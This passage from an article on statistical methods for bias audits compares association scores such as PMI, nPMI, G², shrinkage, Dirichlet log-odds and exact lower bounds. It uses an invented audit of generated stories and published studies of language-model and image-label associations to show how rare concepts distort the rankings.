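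PMI has the same ceiling. Other researchers had adjusted PMI by trial and error to favour common pairs, and Role and Nadif derived formulas for the effects of these variants. PMI² and PMI³ are the probability versions of MI2 and MI3. PMI² adds the logarithm of the joint probability to PMI once, and PMI³ adds it twice. That logarithm is negative, and it is more negative for rarer pairs, so it lowers their scores more.

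If two words occur only together, PMI rises by one bit each time the pair's frequency halves, while PMI² stays the same and PMI³ falls by one bit. In English Wikipedia, the words with the highest PMI for "football" included "midfielder", "cornerbacks" and "goalkeepers". PMI³ instead ranked "league", "clubs" and "england" highly.

These variants behave differently in an audit, because group A always makes up a tenth of the stories. If a concept appears only in stories about A, its PMI is 3.32 bits whether there is one such story or a hundred. Rare concepts therefore tie at this maximum instead of scoring higher the rarer they are. Even PMI² favours common concepts here, because it falls by one bit each time the concept becomes half as common, while PMI³ falls by two.

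### Why significance tests do not remove the singletons

Keeping only the associations that pass the usual significance test does not always remove weakly supported ones. "Smuggler" passes with a G² of 4.6 against a cut-off of 3.84, even though its exact one-sided probability is 0.10.

The cut-off of 3.84 comes from a smooth curve that approximates the distribution of G² when counts are large and G² can take many values. The curve fits singletons poorly because their G² can take only two values. It is 4.6 if the story is about A, which happens one time in ten, and 0.2 if it isn't. One in ten unlinked singletons therefore passes, instead of the one in twenty expected from the curve, and these are the same 500 that share the highest lift.

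The error can go in either direction. The chance that an unlinked concept passes is 10% if it appears in one story, 1% for two, 3% for three, 5% for four and 1% for five, so the nominal 5% is a poor guide to the actual chance at these counts. A common rule of thumb is to distrust the approximation when the expected count is below 5, which in this audit means concepts that appear in fewer than 50 stories. The rule would have disqualified most of Moore's data, since 93% of the word pairs that occurred together more often than chance predicts had expected counts below 5.

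Moore compared G² with Fisher's exact test on all 19.5 million of those pairs. Overall, the two agreed very closely, and a simple formula based on G² predicted the logarithm of the exact probability almost perfectly. They disagreed mainly where the expected counts were smallest. Moore used both methods to estimate what share of the pairs above a given score had reached it by chance. At a cut-off just below the score of two singletons that occur together, the estimate based on G² was about an eighth of the exact one.

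This error is much smaller than the one Dunning found for tests based on the normal distribution, but there is little reason to accept it. Fisher's test took 67 minutes on Moore's data, compared with 57 for the approximation, and an audit has far fewer pairs to test. Le Jeune and colleagues use Fisher's test for each pair of attribute values.

An exact test still doesn't solve the selection problem. Singletons fail it here only because A makes up 10% of the stories. If A made up 4%, every singleton that landed in A would pass, and 5,000 unlinked singletons would produce about 200 "significant" associations. The probability is correct for someone who decided in advance to check only smugglers, but misleading for someone who noticed the smuggler after checking 5,000 concepts, unless they correct for the number of tests.

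### Strong links that other scores bury

Ranking by G², the t-score or an overlap score keeps concepts that appear only once away from the top, but it can also hide uncommon links that are strong and real. Suppose "eviction" appears in ten stories, eight of them about A. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in two million tries, so the link is almost certainly real even if the auditor tested thousands of concepts. If characters worry in half of all stories, including 600 of the 1,000 about A, these scores can still rank "worry" above "eviction", although its link to A is much weaker.

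| Concept | Stories containing it | Stories about A | Lift | G² | t-score | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | 5,000 | 600 | 1.2 | 44.7 | 4.1 | 0.20 |
| Eviction | 10 | 8 | 8 | 27.3 | 2.5 | 0.016 |
| Smuggler | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.002 |

G², the t-score and Dice all rank "worry" above "eviction", although "worry" has a lift of only 1.2. Ranking by lift would put "eviction" above "worry", but it would also put 500 accidental singletons above "eviction".

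These scores also have upper limits, but they constrain rare concepts rather than common ones. Even if every story containing a rare concept is about A, each story can add only about 4.6 to the concept's G², so it would need at least 14 stories to overtake "poor", which has a G² of 63.4. The t-score can't exceed the square root of O, and the limit on Dice is even stricter. A concept that appears in ten stories can't score above 0.02 on Dice, whereas "family" scored 0.17 with no association.

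Shortages are even harder to detect. A concept that never appears with A must appear in at least 29 other stories for its absence to be significant at the 5% level, whereas a surplus can be significant with two stories if both are about A. A list of rare associations will therefore consist almost entirely of concepts the model seems to add to stories about A, even if it leaves out just as many rare ones.

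### Rare in the sample or rare in the model

A concept may be rare in a sample because the model seldom produces it or because the auditor collected few outputs. "Indebted" appears in 1% of the invented stories, so a sample of 100 would contain it about once. If it appeared in one story, there would be a 30% chance that the story was about A, which would make the lift 10. Otherwise, the lift would be 0. Neither is close to the true lift of 3. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 such stories, which is enough to measure the lift easily. If the model writes about smugglers in one story out of 10,000, a sample of a million would also contain about 100 of those, so that link could be measured just as precisely. Noise depends on the number of stories that contain a concept, so a low base rate is a problem only if the sample is too small for it.

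The sample also gives a poor estimate of a singleton's true rate. Suppose there are 50,000 unusual plot elements, each of which the model uses in one story out of 100,000. A sample of 10,000 stories would contain about 4,500 of them exactly once. Each would have an estimated base rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times the true rate. Another 10,000 stories would contain mostly different elements, so a link at the top of the first list would probably be missing from the second.

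A few words are very common, and an enormous number are rare. In a doctoral thesis on word co-occurrence, Evert argued that this makes statistical conclusions unreliable in principle for words or pairs that occur fewer than five times. How well the argument applies to an audit depends on the extractor, because one that uses a short, fixed list of attributes can't produce an enormous number of rare entries.

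With an open-ended list, a larger sample would make the estimates for "indebted" and "eviction" more stable, but it would also add new singletons. Some of these would appear in group A by chance and rank at the top of the list. The maximum lift would not change, because it depends on the base rates.

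## Which corrections for rare concepts work?

A larger sample will still contain concepts that appear in only one story, so the correction has to change either the score or the list of concepts. A good correction would rank "smuggler" lower, because its single appearance could easily be an accident, and would keep "eviction" from falling too far, because it appears in ten stories, eight of them about group A. Several popular corrections do only one of these.

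### Rescaling PMI

nPMI lowers the scores of rare concepts, but not by enough to change the order of "smuggler", "indebted" and "poor". "Eviction" scores 0.29, which puts it above the 500 accidental singletons at 0.25, but "indebted" is still below all of them. A concept that appears in 30 stories about A would need a lift of about 4.3 to overtake them.

The ranking also changes with sample size. A singleton's nPMI falls as the auditor collects more stories, because one story becomes a smaller share of the total. The score for "indebted" stays the same if its share of the stories does. In this audit, "indebted" would rank above the singletons once the sample reached about 200,000 stories.

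Damani and Ghonge (2013), in *Appropriately Incorporating Statistical Significance in PMI*, tested nPMI and 14 other scores against human judgements, using word counts from Wikipedia. nPMI tied for first place at predicting how closely related people consider two words, with a correlation of 0.72 against 0.68 for PMI. For sentence similarity, its correlation was 0.35, about half of PMI's 0.69. Neither task is much like an audit, but nPMI's performance varied so much between them that it needs to be tested on auditing itself.

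PMI² overcorrects and favors common concepts too much. It ranks "poor" first of the three, at −4.47, and "smuggler" last. But "family", which appears in half of all stories and has no association with A, scores higher than "poor", at −4.32.

Damani and Ghonge proposed two corrections of their own. One multiplies PMI by the square root of the larger of the two concepts' totals. In an audit, the larger total is the group's 1,000 stories unless the concept is even more common, so nearly every concept gets the same multiplier and "smuggler" stays on top. The other beat PMI on all four of their test sets. It adds an allowance for chance to the expected count before taking the logarithm:

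log [O ÷ (E + √(larger total) × √(ln δ ÷ −2))]

Here δ is a small probability that the user chooses. With δ = 0.05, the ratio inside the logarithm is 1.18 for "poor", 0.62 for "indebted" and 0.03 for "smuggler". This correction solves the problem with the singleton, but it also makes the model seem to avoid debt in stories about A. The allowance depends on the size of the group and does not depend on how rare the concept is, so it is 39 stories for "indebted", where the expected count is only 10.

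### Minimum counts

The simplest correction is to ignore any concept that appears in fewer than some minimum number of stories, such as ten. This removes every singleton, but the cutoff is arbitrary. "Eviction" appears in exactly ten stories, so raising the minimum to eleven would remove it.

A threshold also leaves the problem in place for concepts just above it. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) illustrates this with a list from *Freakonomics* of the baby names that best signal highly educated parents. The top girls' names were Lucienne, Marie-Claire and Glynnis. Names had to occur at least ten times to qualify, and Monroe and colleagues suspect that the top ones occurred ten times or not many more. In the invented audit, if 1,000 unlinked concepts each appeared in exactly ten stories, about 70 would have a lift of 3 or more by chance, at least as high as the lift of "indebted".

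The effect of a threshold depends on which count it applies to. Church and Hanks applied theirs to the joint count, which suits a search for word pairs. In an audit, a minimum joint count would delete every concept that the model leaves out of stories about A, even one that appears in 500 other stories. A minimum on the concept's total count avoids this.

### Merging wordings

Some concepts are rare only because the extractor counts their different wordings separately. Merging the wordings is the only correction that adds evidence. If "smuggler", "smuggling" and "smuggled" appeared in twelve different stories, two of them about A, the merged concept would have a lift of 1.7, instead of one wording having a lift of 10.

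In *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, Desimone and Alonso Alemany tried this on Spanish stories by Llama 3.3, an open model. They used pairs of prompts that differed in one detail. For example, one prompt was for a story about Ana, a blind person with a work meeting, and the other changed "blind person" to "person with glasses". They reduced each word to its dictionary form and pooled short phrases that had the same content words in any order, such as "enfrentó varios obstáculos" (faced several obstacles) and "obstáculos que había enfrentado" (obstacles that she had faced).

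Stories about disabled characters were far more likely to include phrases such as "any person can overcome" and "became an inspiration", while the comparison stories had more shared laughter and enjoyment of the scenery. This pattern appeared in the pooled phrases but might not have been visible in single words.

Merging did not remove the need for thresholds. Desimone and Alonso Alemany still required at least 40 occurrences for single words, falling to ten for phrases with four content words. They also dropped units with scores between -0.5 and 0.5, because 0.5 was about one standard deviation of the scores they got after dividing the stories at random. Random division is a good way to see how large a score chance can produce, but one standard deviation is a lenient limit. If the random scores followed a bell curve, about a third of unlinked units would fall outside that range.

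Four units in the published example share the highest score, 4.42, probably because phrases that never appeared in one set of stories had infinite scores, which were replaced with the largest finite score in the data. The tied scores don't show how often each unit occurred. Ignoring word order also merges phrases that mean different things. One unit contains both "hacer del mundo" (to make of the world) and "mundo lo hizo" (world made him), which reverse who acts on whom.

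### Shrinkage

Shrinkage keeps every concept on the list but pulls its score towards "no association", and pulls harder when there is less data. The easiest version adds the same constant to the observed and expected counts:

Shrunken lift = (O + k) ÷ (E + k)

With k = 5, "poor" scores 305 ÷ 205, or 1.49. "Indebted" scores 35 ÷ 15, or 2.33, and "smuggler" scores 6 ÷ 5.1, or 1.18. "Indebted" now comes first, because adding five stories barely changes a count of 300 but greatly changes a count of one.

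The choice of k decides the ranking, however.

| k | Poor | Indebted | Eviction | Worry | Smuggler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain lift) | 1.50 | 3.00 | 8.00 | 1.20 | 10.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.90 | 5.67 | 1.20 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 2.33 | 2.17 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.18 | 1.02 |

In Bayesian terms, the constant k represents a belief about lifts before seeing any data. Choosing k = 5 means assuming that about 95% of concepts have a true lift between 0.3 and 2, while k = 0.5 widens that range to between almost zero and 5. An auditor who expects strong stereotypes should therefore choose a smaller constant.

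Drug-safety researchers, who search side-effect reports for unexpected pairs of drug and symptom, often add 0.5. *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib*, a study of a cancer drug, applies this formula and counts a pair as a signal only if the lower end of its 95% interval is above "no association" and its expected count is above 3. The interval rule is useful because adding 0.5 alone leaves "smuggler" above "poor". According to R Documentation's *ic {pvda}*, a manual page for drug-safety software, the lower end can be above "no association" only if the observed count is more than 3. The expected-count rule would be too strict for this audit because it would exclude "eviction", which has an expected count of 1.

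Splitting a dataset in half provides a way to check whether shrinkage helps. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* describes software that compares gene activity between groups. Its developers estimated the differences separately in each half of one dataset and found that the two sets of estimates agreed considerably better after shrinkage. An auditor can do the same with two halves of the stories and several values of k.

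A shrunken score is no longer a lift, and a low score can mean either a weak link or too little data. With k = 5, "worry" and "smuggler" both score about 1.2, but the weak link for "worry" is supported by 5,000 stories, while there is almost no evidence about "smuggler".

### Log odds with a Dirichlet prior

Monroe and colleagues developed a more elaborate form of shrinkage to find the words that separate Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches. In speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000, subtracting one party's word rates from the other's gave lists full of "to" and "the". The log odds ratio, with 0.5 added to the counts, gave obscure words such as "bankruptcy". They add imaginary text to each party's speeches before comparing them, then divide the difference by its uncertainty.

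The imaginary text is the Dirichlet prior, a set of extra counts, one for each word. In the version they recommend, the extra counts are proportional to how common each word is in general, so "the" gets many and "nuclear" gets few. Since a story can contain several concepts at once, an audit needs a separate calculation for each concept, which is either present or absent. Suppose the auditor adds K imaginary stories to each side, and the concept's base rate is p. The four cells become:

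a′ = a + Kp, b′ = b + K(1 − p), c′ = c + Kp, d′ = d + K(1 − p)

The next steps are the log odds ratio, its approximate variance and the z-score:

δ = ln [(a′ × d′) ÷ (b′ × c′)]

Variance of δ ≈ 1/a′ + 1/b′ + 1/c′ + 1/d′

z = δ ÷ √variance

For "indebted" with K = 1,000, each side gains ten stories that mention debt and 990 that don't. The cells become 40, 1,960, 80 and 9,920. The log odds ratio is then 0.93, with a standard error of 0.20 and a z-score of 4.8.

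For "smuggler", the prior adds only a tenth of a smuggler story to each side. The odds ratio falls from infinity to 55, still by far the highest of the three. "Smuggler" drops in the ranking only after δ is divided by its standard error, which gives a z-score of 1.2. An auditor who used the prior but ranked by δ would have gained very little.

| Added to the counts | Poor (z) | Indebted (z) | Smuggler (z) |
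|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 in every cell | 8.2 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 in every cell | 8.2 | 6.3 | 2.02 |
| 1,000 stories per side, at the base rate | 6.1 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 stories per side, at the base rate | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

Adding half a story to every cell, as in the second row, makes all 500 accidental singletons significant at the usual cut-off of z = 1.96. With a prior proportional to the base rate, the z-score for "smuggler" stays below 1.3 for any K. The package *fightin words* uses a flat prior of 0.05 in its introductory example, which happens to be safe here.

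Monroe and colleagues set the size of their prior at 500 words per party per day, roughly the average amount each party said on a topic. "The", "you", "not", "of" and "be" then dropped out of the top 20 Republican words, and stems such as "infant" and "brutal" replaced them. The prior hardly changed the results for topics with a lot of speech and strong disagreement, but it overwhelmed the data for topics with very little.

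The z-score still measures evidence and, like G², favours common concepts. With K = 1,000, "worry" has a lift of 1.2 but scores 4.9, slightly more than "indebted". "Eviction" scores 4.1. Monroe and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't provide a cutoff between words that matter and words that don't. To get one, they suggest using a Laplace prior instead, which sets most differences to exactly zero. When they tried it on speeches congratulating sports teams, where they expected no party divide, only a handful of words kept a small difference. The Laplace prior requires much more computation.

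### From Senate speeches to personas

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) applied the Dirichlet method to text generated by language models. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 2,700 descriptions of imaginary people, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They then looked for words that distinguished each group from a default group, which was white people for ethnicity and men for gender. The other descriptions in the dataset served as the prior. A word counted as distinctive if its z-score was above 1.96. For a combined group such as Asian women, it had to meet this threshold against both white people and men.

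The words for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate", and those for Black women included "strength" and "resilience". None of the main words was negative in tone, so a search for insults would have missed them. A fixed list of stereotypes had also misled the researchers. By that list, GPT-3.5's white personas contained more stereotypes of Black people than its Black personas, because the model also described white people as "tall" and "athletic".

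The cut-off of 1.96 was lenient for a search through a whole vocabulary. Without shrinkage, about 50 of 2,000 unlinked words would exceed it by chance. Requiring a word to pass against two defaults makes chance results less likely, but a single group such as Black people was compared with only one. Some of the significant words are also by-products of grammar. "An" distinguishes Asian personas, presumably because it is the article used before "Asian".

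Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, used the same method to compare how often pronouns accompany occupations in two training corpora, Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages. They marked five of the 20 scores they list as significant. But they tested for differences in both directions using a cut-off of 1.645, which is meant for differences in one direction, so chance would produce about two significant scores. The association of "professor" with masculine pronouns in Wikipedia, at 4.14, would still be significant under a much stricter cut-off.

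*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) sorted distinctive words into categories such as resilience and heritage, then reported the share of personas that contained a word from each category. Using z-scores to identify the words and shares to measure how common they are is sensible, because a z-score, unlike a share, grows with the sample size.

### Intervals and lower bounds

Instead of changing the estimate, an auditor can report how uncertain it is. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, start from a common measure of bias, the PMI of a concept with one group minus its PMI with another. Each PMI is a logarithm of two rates:

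PMI(A, concept) = log [P(concept given A) ÷ P(concept)]

PMI(B, concept) = log [P(concept given B) ÷ P(concept)]

Subtracting the second from the first cancels the overall rate, P(concept), and leaves:

Difference = log [P(concept given A) ÷ P(concept given B)]

The difference between two PMIs is the logarithm of a ratio of rates. In the Wikipedia data, the difference for "nurse" was 1.32 in natural logarithms, so the word was 3.7 times as likely near female words as near male ones. Like the odds ratio, this ratio doesn't depend on how many prompts the auditor used for each group.

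If the concept is rare in both groups, nearly all outputs lack it, and the ratio of rates is almost equal to the odds ratio. For "indebted", the two are 3.86 and 3.95. The approximation is worse for "poor", which is common. The odds ratio is useful here because its logarithm has a well-known standard error:

Standard error = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. For rare concepts, 1/a and 1/c make up nearly all of the error.

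Valentini and colleagues found that knowing how uncertain each bias estimate is can be useful in itself. When they compared the bias of occupation words with the real share of women in each job, giving less weight to uncertain estimates raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.79. In a similar test with first names, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.75.

Ranking by the lower end of the interval takes into account both the strength of an association and the evidence for it. The last column below uses a stricter version that corrects for searching through 5,000 concepts.

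| Concept | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Corrected lower bound (ratio of rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction | 36.3 | 7.7 to 171 | 1.46 |
| Indebted | 3.9 | 2.6 to 6.1 | 1.32 |
| Poor | 1.8 | 1.6 to 2.1 | 1.19 |
| Worry | 1.6 | 1.4 to 1.8 | 1.01 |
| Smuggler (0.5 added to each cell) | 27.0 | 1.1 to 664 | No link found |

Both columns of lower bounds produce the order an auditor would probably want. But the 95% interval for "smuggler" starts at 1.1 (0.10 to 6.50 on the logarithmic scale), which implies a real link based on one story. The half-story added to the empty cell counts as evidence that was never observed, and the formula assumes a normal distribution, which one story can't justify. An exact calculation gives an interval from 0.23 to infinity, which includes 1, the value for no link.

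Evert, in *Measuring Keyness* (2022), recommends ranking by exact lower bounds of this kind. The method takes all outputs that contain the concept and finds an exact interval for the share that belongs to the group. It then converts the end nearer to "no association" into a ratio of rates. Concepts whose interval includes a ratio of 1 score zero on the logarithmic scale. To allow for many comparisons, Evert applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error of 5% by the number of concepts tested. The last column of the table uses this method. It doesn't require adding anything to empty cells, and it finds shortages as well as surpluses. Its intervals are too wide for common concepts such as "worry", because it doesn't account for each story counting only once per concept.

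Fisher's exact test in the programming language R also gives a confidence interval for the odds ratio, according to SIGIL, a set of teaching materials on statistics for linguists.

### The double filter

Another approach is to keep only concepts that pass a significance test corrected for the number of comparisons and also meet a minimum effect size. *StereoTales* uses this kind of filter. With 5,000 concepts, a Bonferroni correction and a minimum lift of 2, "smuggler" fails the significance test, "worry" and "poor" fall below the minimum lift, and "indebted" and "eviction" pass both.

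An experiment with gene chips shows why one condition is not enough. *Development and Validation of an Haemophilus influenzae Supragenome Hybridization (SGH) Array* describes running the same bacterial sample on two chips, so any difference between them was an error. A significance test at the 5% level flagged 120 groups of genes. Requiring a change of at least 1.5 times flagged 30, most of them with weak signals. Far fewer met both conditions. An auditor could run a similar check by using identical prompts twice and counting the false associations that separate the two batches.

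The correction for multiple tests is the main protection against singletons. Under the Bonferroni correction, a concept found only in stories about A must appear in at least five of them to pass, whether the auditor uses Fisher's test or G². A concept that appears in fewer than five stories in total can never pass as a surplus, so an auditor looking only for surpluses can drop it before testing. If that removed 4,000 of the 5,000 concepts, the cut-off would loosen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000. This is a better use of a minimum count than protecting a ranking by lift, because the minimum follows from the test.

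R Documentation's *Compute best-practice keyness measures (corpora)*, the manual page for software that implements Evert's method, strongly recommends a significance filter when ranking by a ratio. Evert considers the filter a weak remedy because it hardly reduces the preference for rare words. A concept with five stories, all about A, would pass the double filter with a lift of 10 and rank above "eviction" and "indebted". The link would probably be real, but its strength would be very uncertain. Ranking the concepts that pass the filter by lower bound instead of lift would give this one a more reasonable rank.

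Some corrections are designed to limit false positives to a certain share of a list, such as 5%. *Filtering, FDR and power* warns that this limit may no longer hold once researchers shorten the list by effect size, and recommends building the minimum effect size into the test. An auditor would then test whether the ratio of rates is significantly above 2, rather than whether it is significantly above 1 with an estimate above 2. This test is much harder to pass. With the correction for 5,000 concepts, even "eviction" and "indebted" would fail, because their lower bounds are 1.46 and 1.32. Both would pass if the auditor had chosen only the five concepts in the table in advance.

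## How much does the choice of statistic change the findings?

In the invented audit, changing only the score moved "smuggler" from first place to last. The choice of score can matter just as much with real data. In *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021) ranked the same image labels by ten scores, and some of the lists had almost nothing in common.

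### Ten scores on the same labels

The labels came from Open Images, a public collection of millions of photographs with nearly 20,000 possible labels, such as "cat", "leather" and "smiling". Aka and colleagues used the labels that an image classifier had predicted. They calculated each label's association with "man" and with "woman", then subtracted one from the other. They ranked the labels by this difference, which they call the association gap.

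People took the photographs in this study, so it was not an audit of generated outputs. A link between "woman" and "lipstick" could come from the pictures or from the classifier, and the counts don't distinguish between the two. But the scores are calculated from counts alone, so the study can show how differently the scores behave.

PMI² and Dice shared only 7 of their top 100 labels, while demographic parity (the difference in rates), Dice and Jaccard shared about 70. The scores differed most in how common their top labels were.

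| Score used for the gap | Rarest label in the top 100 (images) | Most common label in the top 100 (images) |
|---|---|---|
| PMI, PMI², "log-likelihood ratio" | 15 | 10,551 |
| nPMI, divided by the log of the joint probability | 34 | 270,748 |
| nPMI, divided by the log of the label's base rate | 35 | 562,445 |
| t-test | 960 | 562,445 |
| Dice | 2,906 | 562,445 |
| Jaccard | 4,158 | 562,445 |
| Demographic parity, Kendall's rank correlation | 6,104 | 785,045 |

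A label could be in the top 100 for both PMI and demographic parity only if it appeared in between 6,104 and 10,551 images.

With demographic parity, the 15 labels most skewed towards women included "beauty", "happiness", "smile" and "skin", each found in more than 100,000 images. With PMI, they included "Dido flip" (a hairstyle, 140 images), "treggings" (126) and "lace wig" (70), as well as "webcam model" and "gravure idole" (a kind of Japanese pin-up). An auditor who looked only at the top 15 labels would have concluded that the classifier associates women with smiling if they used demographic parity, or with sexualised jobs if they used PMI, and would have missed the other association.

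### Three scores that must agree

PMI, PMI² and the "log-likelihood ratio" had exactly the same top 100. This may look like three methods confirming each other, but the agreement follows from the formulas. Let M and W be the numbers of images labelled "man" and "woman", and let m and w be the numbers of those that also have the label being ranked. The three gaps are then:

PMI gap = ln(m ÷ w) − ln(M ÷ W)

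PMI² gap = 2 × ln(m ÷ w) − ln(M ÷ W)

"Log-likelihood ratio" gap = ln(m ÷ w)

All three gaps rank labels by m ÷ w. M ÷ W is the same for every label, so subtracting its logarithm shifts every label's value by the same amount. Doubling the first term spreads the values out but keeps them in order. The ten scores can therefore produce at most eight different rankings. Aka and colleagues report that more than 99% of label pairs kept the same order under all three gaps. The formulas imply 100%, so the exceptions probably come from ties or rounding.

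The three gaps can still link the same concept to different groups. The table below compares group A with all other protagonists in the invented audit.

| Concept | PMI gap | PMI² gap | "Log-likelihood ratio" gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction | 3.58 | 4.97 | 1.39 |
| Indebted | 1.35 | 0.50 | −0.85 |
| Poor | 0.46 | −1.27 | −1.73 |
| Family | 0 | −2.20 | −2.20 |

The words rank in the same order in every column, but "poor" leans towards A only in the first column. "Family" is equally common in both sets of stories, but only the PMI gap gives it zero. The other two gaps are lower because there are nine times as many stories about other people. An auditor who wants to interpret the sign as well as the ranking should use the PMI gap.

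The name "log-likelihood ratio" is also misleading. This gap only compares two counts and is not Dunning's G², so the study is not evidence that G² favours rare concepts.

Two other scores in the study differ from their usual versions. The "t-test" divides the surplus by the square root of the expected count instead of the observed count, so it is what linguists call a z-score. It scores singletons much higher than the t-score does, with 2.8 for "smuggler" instead of 0.9. The study's formula for Kendall's rank correlation, unlike the standard one, doesn't give zero for independent labels.

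### Is nPMI the best choice?

Aka and colleagues conclude that nPMI is the most useful of the scores because its top 100 includes both rare and common labels. They argue that a common label with a modest skew can matter as much as a rare one with an extreme skew. They also considered sorting labels into frequency bands but rejected this because each band would need its own threshold.

These are sensible reasons to want a list that mixes rare and common labels, but such a list isn't necessarily accurate, since a hundred labels drawn at random would also be mixed. As the paper's title acknowledges, the researchers had no ground truth, meaning no independent record of which links were real. They left a comparison with fully annotated images to future work.

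The nPMI list also mixes rare and common labels less than its range of image counts suggests, since a range depends on only two labels. Of the 15 labels most skewed towards women under nPMI, 14 appeared in no more than 10,551 images, the highest count for any label in PMI's top 100, while "long hair" appeared in 56,832. At least seven of the 15 were also in PMI's top 15. On average, the top 100 labels appeared in about 1,000 images for PMI, 14,000 for this form of nPMI and 155,000 for demographic parity.

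The two forms of nPMI have different problems. One divides the PMI gap by minus the logarithm of the concept's base rate, which greatly favours common concepts. In the invented audit, it gives 0.295 for "worry", 0.293 for "indebted" and 0.287 for "poor". "Worry" scores highest even though it is only 1.2 times as common in stories about A as in the others, while "indebted" is 3.9 times as common.

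The other form divides each PMI by minus the logarithm of its own joint probability before subtracting. It ranks these three concepts more sensibly, with 0.24 for "indebted", 0.15 for "poor" and 0.09 for "worry". But it can show a gap between two groups that the model treats identically. Suppose 1,000 stories are about group A, 4,000 about group B and 5,000 about neither. A concept appears in 30% of the stories about A, 30% of those about B and 10% of the rest. Its PMI is the same for both groups, but its nPMI is 0.12 with A and 0.19 with B, because more stories are about B. Using the same number of prompts for each group would prevent this.

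Neither form solves the problem of singletons. "Smuggler" never appears outside group A, so its nPMI with everyone else is −1 and its gap in the second form is 1.25, far above the 0.47 for "eviction". In the study of Open Images, every label in the top 100 appeared at least once with "man" and once with "woman", so the researchers presumably left out labels with an empty cell.

### nPMI and conditional occurrence

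*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also uses nPMI, in a toolkit that searches collections of text for unexpected links. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits a language model's internal activity into many thousands of features, most of which ideally correspond to a recognisable concept. The toolkit runs each document through a language model and records which features become active. The autoencoder is therefore the extractor, turning each document into a list of the concepts it contains.

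The researchers considered two scores for pairs of features. One was nPMI and the other was conditional occurrence, which is the larger of two shares:

Conditional occurrence = the larger of P(first given second) and P(second given first)

Conditional occurrence is easy to explain and can detect a link that runs in only one direction, but the researchers point out that it ignores base rates. In the invented audit, it would be 1.0 for "smuggler", 0.8 for "eviction", 0.6 for "worry", 0.5 for "family", and 0.3 for both "poor" and "indebted". "Family", which has no association with A, would rank above "poor" and "indebted", which do.

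Conditional occurrence and nPMI also rank pairs differently on real text. In a sample of internet comments, 90% of those with profanity also expressed strong disapproval or contempt, so the conditional occurrence was 0.90, but the nPMI was only 0.41. For discussion of economic policy and criticism of government spending, the conditional occurrence was lower, at 0.48, but the nPMI was higher, at 0.64.

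Jiang and colleagues chose nPMI because it made picking a cut-off easier. Among the million pairs of features they plotted, many more had a high conditional occurrence than a high nPMI. This doesn't show that the pairs above an nPMI cut-off are more often real.

The researchers tested the toolkit on links they had planted themselves. They mixed 990 ordinary texts with ten artificial ones that combined, for example, Croatian with emojis or the rules of baseball with slang. The toolkit found the planted links by looking for pairs with a high nPMI and dissimilar descriptions. A language model given the texts directly was less reliable, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the documents. In a larger test, where 0.5% of the texts were planted, the language model detected the link between Croatian and emojis in two of ten batches.

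The planted links show that the toolkit can find something real, but they don't help choose between the scores, because Jiang and colleagues ran the test only with nPMI. The test also probably favored nPMI, because Croatian is rare in the background texts, and two concepts that appear only together have an nPMI of 1 however rare they are. The links in an audit are usually weaker. The larger test used a cut-off of 0.8, and to reach that in the invented audit, a concept would have to appear in more than 560 stories, all of them about A. An auditor could make the test more relevant by planting moderate links, for example by making a concept twice as common in one group's stories, and checking which scores find them.

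### Tests with a known answer

Linguists can check their scores by asking people which word pairs are collocations, meaning habitual combinations such as "Red Cross". Evert and Krenn (2001), in *Methods for the Qualitative Evaluation of Lexical Association Measures*, did this with adjective-noun pairs from German law texts. Two people reviewed all 4,652 pairs that occurred at least twice, and 737 pairs (15.8%) counted as collocations because at least one reviewer marked them. Evert and Krenn then ranked the pairs by several scores and calculated how many of the top pairs were among these 737.

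| Ranking | Collocations in the top 100 | Collocations in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| G² | 65% | 42.8% |
| t-score | 57% | 42.0% |
| Number of joint occurrences | 51% | 41.2% |
| Chi-square | 36% | 34.0% |
| PMI | 23% | 23.0% |

The top 100 pairs ranked by G² included almost three times as many collocations as the top 100 ranked by PMI. But in the top 500, ranking pairs by how often they occurred worked nearly as well as G².

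The ranking of the statistics changed with the material. For German phrases such as "zur Verfügung stellen" (to make available), taken from a newspaper, the t-score did better than G², and plain counting was at least comparable to G². Evert and Krenn warn that the first few percent of any list are unstable, because a few collocations moving up or down by chance can change the result. Comparisons of the top 15 labels, like the Open Images examples, are therefore only rough illustrations.

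PMI still lagged when they looked only at frequent pairs, though they had expected it to catch up. They attribute much of its poor overall result to the rare pairs that filled its list, which were less likely than frequent pairs to be collocations.

Among the less frequent newspaper phrases, no score did significantly better than choosing at random. Evert and Krenn also checked a random sample of 965 adjective–noun pairs that had occurred only once, and found that 31 (3.2%) were collocations. No score could pick out a substantial number of the collocations among such pairs. These results led them to question the common belief that G² is particularly good with rare words.

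More recent tests have compared more scores without identifying a single best one. Su and colleagues (2024), in *Association measures for collocation extraction*, compared sixteen scores and checked the results automatically against online dictionaries. PMI, Dice and the z-score were better at finding rare collocations when the list was short. G² and the t-score were better at finding common ones, and most scores that favour common collocations overtook the others as the list got longer. An auditor who plans to read fifty entries could therefore need a different score from one who plans to read five thousand.

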